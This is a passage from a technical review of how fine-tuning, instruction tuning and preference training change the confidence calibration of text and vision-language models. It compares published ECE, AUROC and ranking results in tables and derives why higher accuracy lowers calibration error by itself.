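The training loss falls almost to zero while the loss on new questions doubles. AUROC does not change, because multiplying all the scores by the same factor keeps two-option answers in the same order of confidence. Dividing the scores by 3 would completely undo the damage. Temperature scaling uses this idea, dividing a model's scores by one number fitted on held-out examples.

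Scores also grow in real training, although it changes the weights and does not simply multiply the scores. In *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier from scratch with 200 passes over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The average size of its scores kept increasing, both for CIFAR-10 images and for images from a different dataset. In one example, the classifier gave a confidence of 1.0 to an image from each dataset. When the researchers held the overall size of the scores fixed during training, the confidence was 0.66 for the CIFAR-10 image and 0.14 for the other.

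Limiting the size of the weights has a similar effect. According to *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (2023), Guo and colleagues found that weight decay, which penalizes large weights, could make classifiers noticeably better calibrated while barely changing their error rate.

### Why small sets and repeated passes matter

In the two-option model, margins stop growing if some training answers stay wrong. If all the margins have the same size and the model gets a share $a$ of its training questions right, the loss is lowest when its confidence equals $a$. The best margin is 2.0 at 88% correct and 4.6 at 99%. At 100% there is no best margin, because the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

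Cross-entropy therefore matches the model's confidence to its accuracy on the training set. During the first pass over the data, training accuracy is close to accuracy on new questions because the model has not yet seen the answers. From the second pass onwards, the model can memorise answers, which can push training accuracy towards 100%.

A model reaches this stage sooner on a small training set because it has fewer examples to memorise and sees each one again sooner. Yaldiz and colleagues went through their training set five times in about 80 updates. The same number of updates would have covered less than a tenth of Xie and colleagues' much larger training set.

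*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) followed text-only models through ten passes over their training data. The log probabilities, averaged over each answer's tokens, shifted upwards during training. For Llama 3.1-8B on SQuAD, a set of questions about written passages, confidence rose for 53% of answers from one pass to the next, but fewer than one in six of those answers improved in quality. Confidence therefore grew without a matching gain in quality, as the margin argument predicts. Many of the answers that did not improve may already have been right, so the extra confidence was not necessarily misplaced.

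### Training on questions the model can already answer

If a model's confidence grows once it gets its training examples right, the examples it could already answer before fine-tuning should cause the most overconfidence. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* on text-only models, mainly Llama3-8B.

They first sorted OpenBookQA's training questions by what the model already knew. They asked the model each question with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples, and also sampled answers at random. A question counted as known if the model's most likely answer was right with all ten prompts, and as unknown if the model never produced the right answer. They left out the questions in between and built six training sets of equal size from the rest, ranging from entirely unknown to entirely known. They then fine-tuned the model on each set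 with LoRA.

ECE rose with the share of known examples, but accuracy showed no such trend. Even replacing one-fifth of an all-unknown set with known examples raised ECE. The pattern was the same on two datasets the model had not trained on, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and MathQA. Wang and colleagues also found it with Llama2-13B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, and with medical questions that required free-text answers.

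In the model trained on known examples, accuracy levelled off after about 200 updates but confidence kept climbing, whereas accuracy and confidence rose together in the model trained on unknown examples. By update 600, the model trained on known examples had an average confidence above 85% on both right and wrong answers. Its AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the model trained on unknown examples. The harm therefore went beyond a uniform increase in confidence, which would have left AUROC unchanged in the two-option model.

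The margin argument explains most of this. The right answer to a known example already has the highest score when fine-tuning starts, so almost from the first update the example's loss can fall only if its margin widens. With an unknown example, a wrong answer has the highest score at first, and until that changes, any general growth in the scores raises the example's loss.

However, the all-known training set is also an extreme case of unrepresentative data. The model could answer every question in it before training, which was not true of the test questions, so training on it never penalized certainty. An ordinary training set mixes known and unknown questions. When Wang and colleagues trained on a random sample of the same size from OpenBookQA, ECE stayed between the values for the all-known and all-unknown sets throughout training. Their experiment is good evidence that known examples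 raise confidence, but it probably overstates how much they do so in an ordinary dataset.

### A remedy for known examples

Removing known examples did not reliably improve calibration. Deleting 25% of them improved it on ARC-Challenge but worsened it on OpenBookQA. Wang and colleagues' method, CogCalib, instead keeps all the examples and adds a term to the loss for known ones that discourages extreme confidence. Unknown examples keep the ordinary cross-entropy loss. CogCalib treats an example as known if its current loss is below a threshold, which is reset during training using a separate set of examples.

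In one version, this term is label smoothing, which sets the target for the right answer slightly below 100%. With two options and a smoothing rate of 0.1, the target is 95%. The loss is then lowest at a margin of 2.9, even if the model gets every training question right, so training no longer pushes the margin to grow without limit.

The table compares ordinary SFT with this version of CogCalib for Llama3-8B. Each model is tested on the task it was trained on. In WinoGrande, the model chooses which of two nouns fits a sentence.

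| Task | Training examples | Accuracy, %: SFT → CogCalib | ECE, percentage points: SFT → CogCalib |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 580 | 78.00 → 80.10 | 20.50 → 8.90 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 81.40 → 81.60 | 16.50 → 4.80 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 2,258 | 84.50 → 84.50 | 14.80 → 4.10 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,452 | 84.80 → 85.60 | 11.20 → 2.50 |
| BoolQ | 8,427 | 90.09 → 90.15 | 9.54 → 1.97 |

The SFT columns are strong evidence for the margin argument. If the models were overconfident at every level, their average confidence was their accuracy plus their ECE, which is between 96% and 99.6% on every task. After ordinary SFT, then, the models were close to certain of nearly all their answers, whether they were right 78% or 90% of the time. The two WinoGrande sets show this most clearly because they differ only in size. The larger set lowered ECE by about six points by raising accuracy, while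 average confidence rose slightly, from about 98.5% with the small set to 99.3% with the larger one.

CogCalib lowered ECE by more than half on all five tasks without reducing accuracy. Its advantage over temperature scaling is less certain. Wang and colleagues report that temperature scaling reduced ECE on OpenBookQA only from 11.2 to 9.9, a surprisingly small gain. Temperature scaling divides a model's logits by a constant, and some constant will always bring average confidence down to the level of accuracy, so the researchers may not have found a good one.

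More importantly, these comparisons have no figures for the models before fine-tuning, so they show that ordinary SFT left the models overconfident, but not that it made them more so. After SFT on CommonsenseQA, Yaldiz and colleagues' 4B model also looks poorly calibrated beside CogCalib's results, even though its ECE had fallen by more than half.

### What this implies for a strong LVLM

Wang and colleagues tested no vision-language models, so any conclusion about LVLMs from their results is an inference. A strong LVLM can already answer many questions about everyday photographs. If a user fine-tunes it on these photographs, most of the training examples will be known ones, and its confidence should start to grow faster than its accuracy early in training. The model would have more to learn from brain scans or images of an unusual industrial defect, so its confidence and accuracy should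 rise together for longer.

Fine-tuning on familiar images need not harm calibration. Zhou, Yang and Zhao's LVLM classified nearly all CIFAR-10 images correctly even before fine-tuning, and its ECE fell slightly afterwards. Because its accuracy after fine-tuning was 97%, its ECE would have been only 0.03 even if it had been completely certain of every answer. The risk is greater when the training images are easier than those the model is later used on, for example if a hospital trains a model on clear-cut X-rays and then uses it on doubtful ones. Tuning can also worsen the calibration of CLIP-type models on classes outside their training set. For such classes, *M-PFT* (2026) reports an average ECE of 4.43 percentage points for untuned CLIP and 12.63 after prompt tuning with CoOp.

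A team can estimate the risk of overconfidence before fine-tuning by asking the original model the training questions several times with different prompts. If the model nearly always answers correctly, fine-tuning on those questions will improve its accuracy little but make it considerably more confident.

### Base models and their instruction-tuned versions

Other evidence comes from comparing text models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a base model, one that only continues text, to follow requests. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested both versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They used the same prompt for both versions and measured confidence by the probabilities of the answer letters.

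| Average over six models | Base | Instruction-tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, % | 68.1 | 71.8 | +3.7 |
| ECE | 0.062 | 0.193 | +0.131 |
| Brier score | 0.153 | 0.217 | +0.065 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe these changes as 3.7%, 13.1% and 6.5%, but they are differences in percentage points. In relative terms, ECE roughly tripled and the Brier score rose by about 42%. Higher accuracy normally lowers the Brier score, so the loss of calibration must have outweighed the benefit of the extra correct answers.

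ECE rose in all six models, but by very different amounts. For example, it rose from 0.057 to 0.080 in the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 and from 0.062 to 0.384 in the 4-billion-weight Gemma 3. Adding the chat template, the fixed layout that marks which words come from the user and which from the model, raised average ECE by another 0.027. The absolute values are not comparable with most other reported ECEs because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues counted the confidence in all four options, not just the chosen one.

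Instruction tuning is also very different from fine-tuning on a small labelled set. It is meant to make a model generally helpful, and it usually combines SFT with preference training, which trains the model to favour whichever of two responses people prefer. The comparison shows that accuracy and calibration can move in opposite directions on a large scale, but it can't show which stage of training was responsible.

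### An accuracy threshold for calibration

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, offer a theory of when a text model can gain accuracy and stay calibrated. They define a threshold, $a^*$, as the highest accuracy a model can have with an ECE of zero. A model with accuracy below $a^*$ can reach an ECE of zero without losing accuracy, which they call the calibratable regime. Above $a^*$ is the non-calibratable regime, where a model's ECE must be greater than zero.

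They also derive a ceiling. For any accuracy $a$, some model exists with

$$\text{ECE} \le 2\,|a^* - a|$$

where ECE is a version averaged over all the answer options. If the threshold were 60%, for example, a model with 65% accuracy could keep its ECE to 0.10 or less, but could not bring it to zero.

The second half of the theory is true by definition. If a model had an ECE of zero and an accuracy above $a^*$, it would be the most accurate calibrated model, so the threshold would rise to its accuracy. Xiao and colleagues do not calculate $a^*$ for any model, and they say that it depends on the architecture and training methods available. The threshold also cannot be a limit on calibration alone, since any model can reach an ECE of zero by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. At most, the threshold describes what a particular kind of model can reach through a particular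 kind of training.

Their experiments are more informative. They fine-tuned four preference-trained text models with a form of LoRA, making five passes over 3,000 multiple-choice questions. One version trained the models only on the answer letters, which is ordinary SFT. The other also trained them to predict the text of the questions, which raised accuracy much further.

| Model | Before: accuracy, ECE | Trained on answers: accuracy, ECE | Trained on questions and answers: accuracy, ECE |
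|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 62%, 0.195 | 64%, 0.024 | 90%, 0.088 |
| Vicuna-7B | 43%, 0.142 | 45%, 0.038 | 83%, 0.122 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 62%, 0.156 | 66%, 0.054 | 88%, 0.100 |
| Mistral-7B | 63%, 0.201 | 65%, 0.065 | 91%, 0.098 |

Xiao and colleagues place the models in the last column above the threshold. All four became much more accurate, but their ECE was higher than after training on the answers alone. Adding a calibration-error penalty to the loss lowered accuracy for every model but substantially reduced ECE only for Vicuna-7B.

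These results only partly support the overconfidence view, because every ECE in the last column is still lower than the model's starting ECE. The large gains in accuracy may also be specific to the datasets used for training questions. With the calibration penalty, the Llama model reached 83% on new questions from those datasets but only 80% on ARC-Challenge, the same as after training on the answers alone.

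### How much of the harm comes from preference training

Xiao and colleagues attribute the poor calibration of their starting models to preference training. Suppose that 70% of people prefer one response to another. Preference training tends to push the model's relative probability for the favoured response well above 70%, and Xiao and colleagues argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option. Xie and colleagues also trace overconfidence to reinforcement learning and think SFT corrects it. On this account, the middle column of the table above is evidence for SFT, and the comparison of base and instruction-tuned models is not evidence against it.

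The reply is convincing for models that start out overconfident, but SFT can also harm calibration by itself. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned text-only base models on general instructions, with no preference training, and found that calibration on MMLU worsened.

The amount of miscalibration depended on the training data. Llama3-8B had an ECE of 0.113 on MMLU after SFT on the Alpaca dataset and 0.038 after SFT on OpenHermes, with accuracies within two points of each other. Label smoothing at a rate of 0.1 reduced these ECEs to 0.073 and 0.016 and changed accuracy by less than one point. Label smoothing removes the reward for ever-larger margins, so these reductions suggest that growing margins caused a good part of the miscalibration.

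The models in Huang and colleagues' study were trained on general instructions and tested on a multiple-choice exam, so the training data did not represent the test. The result is therefore consistent with the proper-scoring argument, but it does show that preference training is not the only cause of overconfidence.

### Whether the models trained for too long

Supporters of SFT can also reply that overconfidence comes from continuing to train after accuracy has nearly stopped improving. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with known examples, stopping at about 200 updates would have given nearly the same accuracy as stopping at 600, with less overconfidence. The Llama3-8B result in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* also fits this explanation, since later training steps more than doubled ECE while raising accuracy by 0.4 points.

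According to this reply, the mechanism is real but doesn't necessarily do damage in practice. Whether it does depends largely on how users decide when to stop fine-tuning. Accuracy on held-out examples is a poor guide because it hardly changes as margins grow. The loss on those examples does change. In the two-option model, it doubled while accuracy stayed at 88%. Stopping when that loss begins to rise limits the growth in confidence, although it may slightly reduce accuracy.

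## The view that the direction of change cannot be predicted

According to each of the first two views, fine-tuning pushes calibration in one direction. Other researchers have measured changes in both directions and concluded that there is no general rule. The main evidence is a 2024 comparison of LVLMs before and after instruction tuning and a 2026 study of text-only models. Both sets of results are mixed, but the LVLM results follow a clearer pattern than the researchers' conclusion suggests, and the text-only study has problems that make its even split between the two directions hard to trust.

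### LLaVA-1.5 before and after instruction tuning

In *Unveiling Uncertainty*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested the LVLMs LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL. Both date from 2023 and are much weaker than today's models, so the exact figures are mostly of historical interest. The comparison is still useful because it measures the same LVLMs before and after training.

LLaVA-1.5's training has two stages. Stage 1 trains only the projection layer, which converts the vision encoder's image vectors into a form that the language model can use. Stage 2 trains the projection layer and the language model together on instructions about images. The vision encoder stays fixed in both stages. Chen and colleagues tested the versions with 7 and 13 billion weights after each stage. They also compared Qwen-VL with Qwen-VL-Chat, its instruction-tuned version.

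They drew random samples from seven sets of visual questions and used answer probability as the confidence. These are the results on MMBench, a broad test of perception and reasoning:

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.542 → 0.741 | 0.448 → 0.757 | 0.118 → 0.075 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.636 → 0.741 | 0.423 → 0.836 | 0.235 → 0.101 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.742 → 0.762 | 0.604 → 0.755 | 0.137 → 0.079 |

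ECE fell for all three models, but in different ways. The 7B model was underconfident after stage 1 and close to calibrated on average after stage 2. The 13B model went from underconfident by 0.21 to overconfident by about 0.10. Its ECE more than halved only because its overconfidence was smaller than its earlier underconfidence.

On other question sets, ECE often rose:

| Question set | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Qwen-VL |
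|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenShot (stills from films) | 0.145 → 0.061 | 0.275 → 0.077 | 0.179 → 0.062 |
| Creature (habits of living things) | 0.162 → 0.092 | 0.157 → 0.040 | 0.173 → 0.158 |
| MMBench | 0.118 → 0.075 | 0.235 → 0.101 | 0.137 → 0.079 |
| BilbaoQA2 | 0.058 → 0.081 | 0.207 → 0.096 | 0.113 → 0.145 |
| SEED-Bench | 0.075 → 0.105 | 0.101 → 0.139 | 0.072 → 0.071 |
| RealworldQA | 0.086 → 0.058 | 0.091 → 0.131 | 0.063 → 0.068 |
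| MathVerse (mathematics with diagrams) | 0.059 → 0.202 | 0.106 → 0.197 | 0.055 → 0.146 |

ECE fell in 12 of the 21 comparisons and rose in nine, including all three on MathVerse. Chen and colleagues conclude that changes in calibration may not be directly tied to fine-tuning, and that calibration stays fairly stable overall. The average ECE supports their claim of stability, since it moved only from 0.127 to 0.104. But individual ECEs fell by as much as 0.198 and rose by as much as 0.143, so calibration is not very stable for someone using the model on one kind of question.

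### A consistent rise in confidence

Confidence changed far more consistently than ECE did. Mean confidence rose in all 21 comparisons, and in 19 of them it rose by more than accuracy did. Averaged over all 21, accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.63 and confidence from 0.41 to 0.70. Mean confidence was below accuracy in 19 comparisons before instruction tuning and above it in 17 afterwards.

ECE ignores the sign of the error, so this steady rise in confidence can lower it or raise it. The rise brings a very underconfident model closer to calibration, even if it overshoots, but makes a nearly calibrated model overconfident. The starting ECEs fit this explanation well, since ECE fell in all ten comparisons that began above 0.115 and rose in nine of the eleven that began below it.

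Part of this pattern could be chance. The 0.115 cut-off was chosen after looking at the results, and if ECE is a noisy measure, high values will tend to fall and low ones to rise when measured again. Some of the samples also seem small. Every accuracy on RealworldQA is a whole percentage, which suggests about 100 questions, and on a set of that size even a perfectly calibrated model would typically have an ECE of 0.05 to 0.1. The small changes on RealworldQA therefore mean very little. But chance would not raise mean confidence in every comparison, and it is unlikely to explain a fall in ECE from 0.275 to 0.077.

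The rise in confidence is clearest on the mathematical questions in MathVerse. Instruction tuning raised the 7B model's mean confidence there from 0.235 to 0.414, while its accuracy fell slightly, from 0.238 to 0.215. Both accuracy scores are close to what guessing among four options would give.

Some of the initial underconfidence may have come from the answer format rather than the questions. After stage 1, the 13B model's mean confidence on MathVerse was only 0.182, whereas a model that divides all its probability among four options must give its first choice at least 0.25. The model was probably giving a good deal of probability to tokens other than option letters, because it had not yet learned to answer with them. If so, stage 2 raised its confidence partly by teaching it the format.

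The models also had little training in using images. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues replaced the images with accurate written descriptions. After stage 1, LLaVA was much more confident with the descriptions than with the images, but after stage 2 the difference was small.

A stage 1 model is a poor stand-in for the LVLM that a hospital or company would fine-tune today. Stage 2 is broad instruction tuning, not training on a small labelled set. A released LVLM has already been through stage 2, so it has learned the answer format and is more likely to start out overconfident. In this respect, comparing stage 1 with stage 2 is more like Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' comparison of base text models with their instruction-tuned versions. They found that average ECE roughly tripled, while in Chen and colleagues' LVLMs it fell slightly. The starting points may explain the difference, because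 the base text models began with an average ECE of only 0.062 and so had much less underconfidence to correct.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether training on images had changed calibration on text. They compared four LVLMs with the language models they were built from, using five sets of text questions. ECE fell in 13 of the 20 comparisons and rose in seven. Four of the increases were in LLaVA-1.5-13B, whose ECE on OpenBookQA rose from 0.064 to 0.177 as its mean confidence rose from 0.68 to 0.84. ECE fell on all five sets for the LLaVA model built on Llama 2, so the language model or the training data seems to matter as well as the type of training.

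### Twelve confidence scores in six text models

*Confident in a Confidence Score* makes the strongest claim that the direction of change is unpredictable. The researchers fine-tuned six text-only models, from the small and fairly old BART to Qwen2.5-14B, on three tasks that require generated text: translation from English to Afrikaans, questions about written passages (SQuAD) and school mathematics (GSM8K). They computed twelve confidence scores for each model and task, giving 216 configurations. Some scores used token probabilities, some compared several outputs for the same question, and some combined the two.

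They judged each score by its prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which tests how well confidence ranks answers. To calculate it, they discarded answers one by one, starting with the least confident, and tracked the average quality of those that remained. The area under this curve is then compared with two others, one for discarding answers at random and one for an oracle that always discards the worst remaining answer:

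$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{conf}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

A PRR of 1 means that confidence ranks the answers as well as the oracle does, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative value means it does worse than chance.

Suppose four answers, ranked from most to least confident, are right, wrong, right and wrong. The share of right answers is 0.50 among all four, 0.67 among the top three, 0.50 among the top two and 1.00 for the top one, which averages 0.667. The oracle discards both wrong answers first and averages 0.792, while random discarding averages 0.500. The PRR is therefore (0.667 − 0.500) / (0.792 − 0.500), or 0.57.

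After fine-tuning, PRR fell in 112 of the 216 configurations and rose in 104. The change was statistically significant in 43 of the falls and 47 of the rises. The researchers conclude that nobody can predict the direction from the model before fine-tuning.

They also trained on 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 examples for a fixed number of passes, and the size of the training set made a significant difference to PRR in 31 configurations. Larger sets also meant more updates, so they repeated the test with 2,500 updates for every size and found a significant difference in 13. With only three runs per setting, the test could easily have missed smaller differences. Across all models, tasks and scores, the largest drop in PRR from one pass over the data to the next was 0.290. For average token probability, the score closest to the answer probability used elsewhere in this literature, the largest drop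 was 0.200.

### Why ranking results only partly conflict with the first view

PRR does not test calibration in the strict sense. If every confidence in the example above were halved, the PRR would still be 0.57, although the match between confidence and accuracy would change. Several of the twelve scores, such as the variation between sampled outputs, are not probabilities, so their values cannot be compared directly with accuracy.

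PRR and ECE can therefore both fall, and *Confident in a Confidence Score* does not contradict Yaldiz and colleagues' results. On XSTest, their 1.7B model ranked its answers slightly less well after fine-tuning, even though its ECE fell.

Some conflict remains because the cross-entropy argument also applies to ranking. A model whose confidence equalled its true chance of being right on each question would rank its answers as well as possible. Repeated falls in PRR on single-letter answers would suggest that fine-tuning usually stops well short of this ideal. But the argument is weaker for the translations, short phrases and worked solutions in this study, which can be worded in many ways.

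### Problems with the even split

The figures of 112 and 104 also appear to include a mistake. Some of the scores, such as token entropy, are higher when the model is less confident, and the researchers do not seem to have reversed them before counting. For BART on the translation task, for example, the PRR of average token probability rose by 0.209 while that of average token entropy fell by 0.208. Both changes almost certainly reflect the same improvement, but the researchers seem to have counted one as a gain and the other as a loss. Since roughly half the scores rise with confidence and half fall, the two totals would be nearly even whatever fine-tuning did.

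Average token probability does not have this problem. Its PRR rose in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task: all six models on SQuAD, five in translation and two in mathematics. The task seems to have made a large difference. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where the AUROC of average token probability rose for four of the six models and fell for Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B.

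However, the paper's figures are inconsistent. In the main results, the PRR of Llama 3.1-8B's average token probability on GSM8K fell by 0.257 after fine-tuning, but in an appendix it rises from 0 to 0.274. Until the researchers explain the difference, both the even split and the 13 improvements are weak evidence.

The researchers note that before fine-tuning, the models were continuing text rather than really attempting the task, so their confidence may not have meant much. They therefore also compared the models after one pass with those at the end of training. PRR was lower at the end in 110 configurations, but significantly so in only two. Most of the clear changes seem to have come during the first pass, when the models were learning the task.

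### Newer LVLMs before and after fine-tuning

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have studied calibration far less in vision-language models than in other networks. Some recent work, such as *VL-Calibration* (2026) with Qwen3-VL, trains the confidence that a model states instead of measuring how ordinary fine-tuning changes the probability it assigns to its answers.

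Pandey and colleagues report figures from before and after fine-tuning for two LVLMs, Gemma 3 4B and LLaVA-OneVision. They fine-tuned each with LoRA, making six passes over 1,793 radiology examples from VQA-RAD or ten passes over 12,000 science questions from ScienceQA. One version used focal loss, and another added a calibration term called AlignCal.

| Model and test set | ECE before | After focal loss | After focal loss and AlignCal |
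|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, VQA-RAD | 0.375 | 0.178 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B, ScienceQA | 0.398 | 0.232 | 0.058 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, VQA-RAD | 0.232 | 0.105 | 0.093 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, ScienceQA | 0.335 | 0.096 | 0.068 |

ECE fell in all four cases, even after up to ten passes over the data, which should cause overconfidence if the margin argument is right. But there is no version trained with plain cross-entropy, and the choice of loss clearly matters even when the model and data are the same. On VQA-RAD, Gemma's ECE was 0.282 after training with label smoothing, 0.178 with focal loss, and 0.137 with AlignCal added.

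AlignCal adds the following term to the loss, where $p_y$ is the probability of the right answer and $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the answer the model prefers:

$$p_y(1 - p_{\max}) + (1 - p_y)\,p_{\max}$$

Pandey and colleagues derive AlignCal as an approximation to an upper bound on calibration error. On its own, it would encourage certainty: in the earlier example where B is right 70% of the time, its average is lowest when the model gives B a probability of 1. Focal loss encourages underconfidence, with its lowest average at about 0.58. Adding AlignCal to focal loss at the weight that Pandey and colleagues used moves the minimum to about 0.67, much closer to the true 0.70. This may be why the combination did better than focal loss alone.

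Much of the drop in Gemma's ECE on VQA-RAD may come from higher accuracy. Before fine-tuning, Gemma answered 59.4% of the questions correctly. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence was about 0.97. With confidence unchanged, a rise in accuracy to 79% would have been enough to lower ECE to 0.178. Pandey and colleagues report accuracy only for a larger system in which several models debate the answer, not for the fine-tuned model alone.

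Gemma's starting ECE of 0.398 on ScienceQA is harder to accept. The model was right 71% of the time, so its ECE would have been only 0.29 even if it had been completely certain of every answer. Pandey and colleagues describe Gemma as overconfident on this test, but overconfidence alone can't explain the reported value. Either many of its confidences were too low, or the accuracy and the ECE came from different runs.

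Their figures for other LVLMs, which they tested without fine-tuning, show a clearer sign of possible measurement error. InternVL-4B had an ECE of 0.021 on ScienceQA but 0.681 on VQA-RAD, where its accuracy was 68%. The ECE would roughly equal the accuracy if the model's confidence were close to zero on every question. That makes no sense for a model choosing between yes and no, so the method probably used the wrong probabilities. Two of the other models show the same pattern. If a team started from a figure like this, almost any fine-tuning would seem to improve calibration.

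Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on three image sets, including EuroSAT, in which the model identifies which of ten types of land cover a satellite image shows. Accuracy on EuroSAT rose from 50% to 88% on average over three runs. ECE after fine-tuning was very low (0.017) in one of those runs, but they do not report the ECE before fine-tuning. The result shows that an LVLM can be well calibrated after training on 640 satellite images (along with about 3,000 images of other kinds), but not that training improved its calibration.

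### How much a team can predict

A model's initial calibration does not reliably predict whether fine-tuning will improve or worsen it. Chen and colleagues' results might suggest that fine-tuning helps models that start out badly calibrated and harms those that start out well calibrated, but the text-only results from Yaldiz and colleagues and *Bayesian-LoRA* do not fit this pattern. Neither does Zhou and colleagues' LVLM, whose calibration on textures got slightly worse despite having plenty of room to improve.

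This view does not consider where training is likely to leave the model's calibration. Cross-entropy pulls average confidence towards accuracy on the training examples, so a model that does much better on those than on new questions will probably be overconfident on the new questions by about the difference. This would explain why Zhou and colleagues' LVLM was well calibrated on new pet photographs, which resembled its training images, but not on textures, which were unlike them.

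The gap should be smallest when a model can't memorise the answers and the training data closely match the data it will be used on. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) may be an example. It fine-tuned text-only models to predict people's next "like" in Luxembourgish data, a task no model could be expected to get right every time. The 8B model's accuracy rose, and its ECE after fine-tuning was only 0.0056. Its mean confidence was 0.78 when it was right and 0.66 when it was wrong. Together, these figures imply an accuracy of about 75%. A 3B model was almost as well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.0087.

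A team can measure ECE before fine-tuning, but it can measure the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on new questions only after training starts. The claim that the direction of change cannot be predicted from the original model alone is therefore probably right in many cases. After a few hundred updates, testing the model on held-out questions should make the direction much easier to predict.

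## How higher accuracy lowers calibration error by itself

ECE compares a model's confidence with its accuracy, so it can fall after fine-tuning because the confidence changed or simply because the model got more answers right. A fall caused by higher accuracy is a real improvement, since a displayed confidence of 95% is closer to the truth when 85% of answers are right than when 75% are. But any method that raised accuracy would have produced it, so it is not evidence that fine-tuning improved the confidence values themselves.

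### Why each point of accuracy removes a point of ECE

Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 and gets 70% of them right. Its ECE is 0.25. If fine-tuning raises accuracy to 80% and leaves every confidence at 0.95, ECE drops to 0.15.

The confidences don't have to be identical for this to happen. If the model is overconfident in every bin, confidence exceeds accuracy in each one, and the absolute value signs in the definition of ECE make no difference:

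$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\left(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\right) = \bar{c} - a$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the mean confidence over all answers and $a$ is the accuracy. As long as the model stays overconfident in every bin and $\bar{c}$ is fixed, each extra percentage point of accuracy lowers ECE by exactly one point. The number of bins and their edges then have no effect.

The equality appears in published figures. *Chinese Decision* (2026), which describes a family of language models for making decisions, reports an ECE of 2.89 percentage points on general questions for a 4-billion-weight model. The model's mean confidence exceeded its accuracy by the same amount.

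The Brier score has the same problem. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that if every answer has confidence $q$, the Brier score is $q^2 + a(1 - 2q)$, which falls as accuracy rises whenever $q$ is above 0.5. In the example above, the score falls from 0.27 to 0.18. AUROC stays at 0.5 because the confidence is constant.

### A test with confidence held fixed

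The equality gives a simple way to estimate how much of a fall in ECE comes from accuracy alone, using only the accuracy and ECE that most papers report. Let $a_0$ and $\text{ECE}_0$ be the original model's figures and $a_1$ the accuracy after fine-tuning. If the original model was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was $a_0 + \text{ECE}_0$. Holding that fixed and inserting the new accuracy gives

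$$\text{predicted ECE} = a_0 + \text{ECE}_0 - a_1$$

If the measured ECE is close to the prediction, higher accuracy accounts for the change in ECE. If it is well below the prediction, confidence must have moved closer to accuracy. If it is above the prediction, the change in confidence made calibration worse, even if ECE fell overall.

Yaldiz and colleagues' text-only Qwen3 models suit this test because nearly all of the original models' confidence values were close to 1. On CommonsenseQA, the original 1.7B model had an accuracy of 67.49% and an ECE of 29.91 points, so its mean confidence was 97.40%. SFT raised accuracy to 68.55%, which by itself would have lowered ECE to 28.85 points, but the measured ECE was 7.36. The higher accuracy therefore accounts for only 1.06 points of the 22.55-point drop in ECE, and lower confidence accounts for the other 21.49.

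The 4B model's result on OpenAI Moderation, where the task is to label messages safe or unsafe, is very different. ECE fell by 19.03 points, and 13.47 of those came from accuracy rising from 74.07% to 87.54%. Improved confidence accounted for the rest, less than a third of the drop.

The table shows the results of the test for all twelve combinations of model and test set. It also includes GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that makes sampled answers more likely if they score better than others to the same question. All values are percentages or percentage points.

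| Test set | Model | Mean confidence before | SFT: predicted ECE, measured ECE | GRPO: predicted ECE, measured ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 1.7B | 97.40 | 28.85, 7.36 | 23.73, 24.39 |
| | 4B | 97.93 | 18.81, 8.81 | 16.09, 16.98 |
| | 8B | 97.29 | 15.96, 5.96 | 13.51, 14.80 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.7B | 97.77 | 18.57, 4.60 | 11.60, 11.52 |
| | 4B | 99.07 | 9.27, 4.76 | 6.28, 6.74 |
| | 8B | 98.82 | 7.02, 4.29 | 4.43, 4.88 |
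| OpenAI Moderation | 1.7B | 98.37 | 14.64, 3.52 | 10.57, 12.20 |
| | 4B | 98.36 | 10.82, 5.26 | 9.38, 11.00 |
| | 8B | 99.11 | 11.03, 3.91 | 10.30, 10.68 |
| XSTest | 1.7B | 97.86 | 21.86, 11.93 | 18.08, 20.22 |
| | 4B | 99.07 | 12.85, 8.26 | 11.29, 12.21 |
| | 8B | 99.01 | 12.23, 6.84 | 12.79, 13.54 |

After SFT, the measured ECE was well below the prediction in every row. Higher accuracy explains only about a quarter of the average fall in ECE that Yaldiz and colleagues found with SFT.

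### Reinforcement learning improves ECE through accuracy

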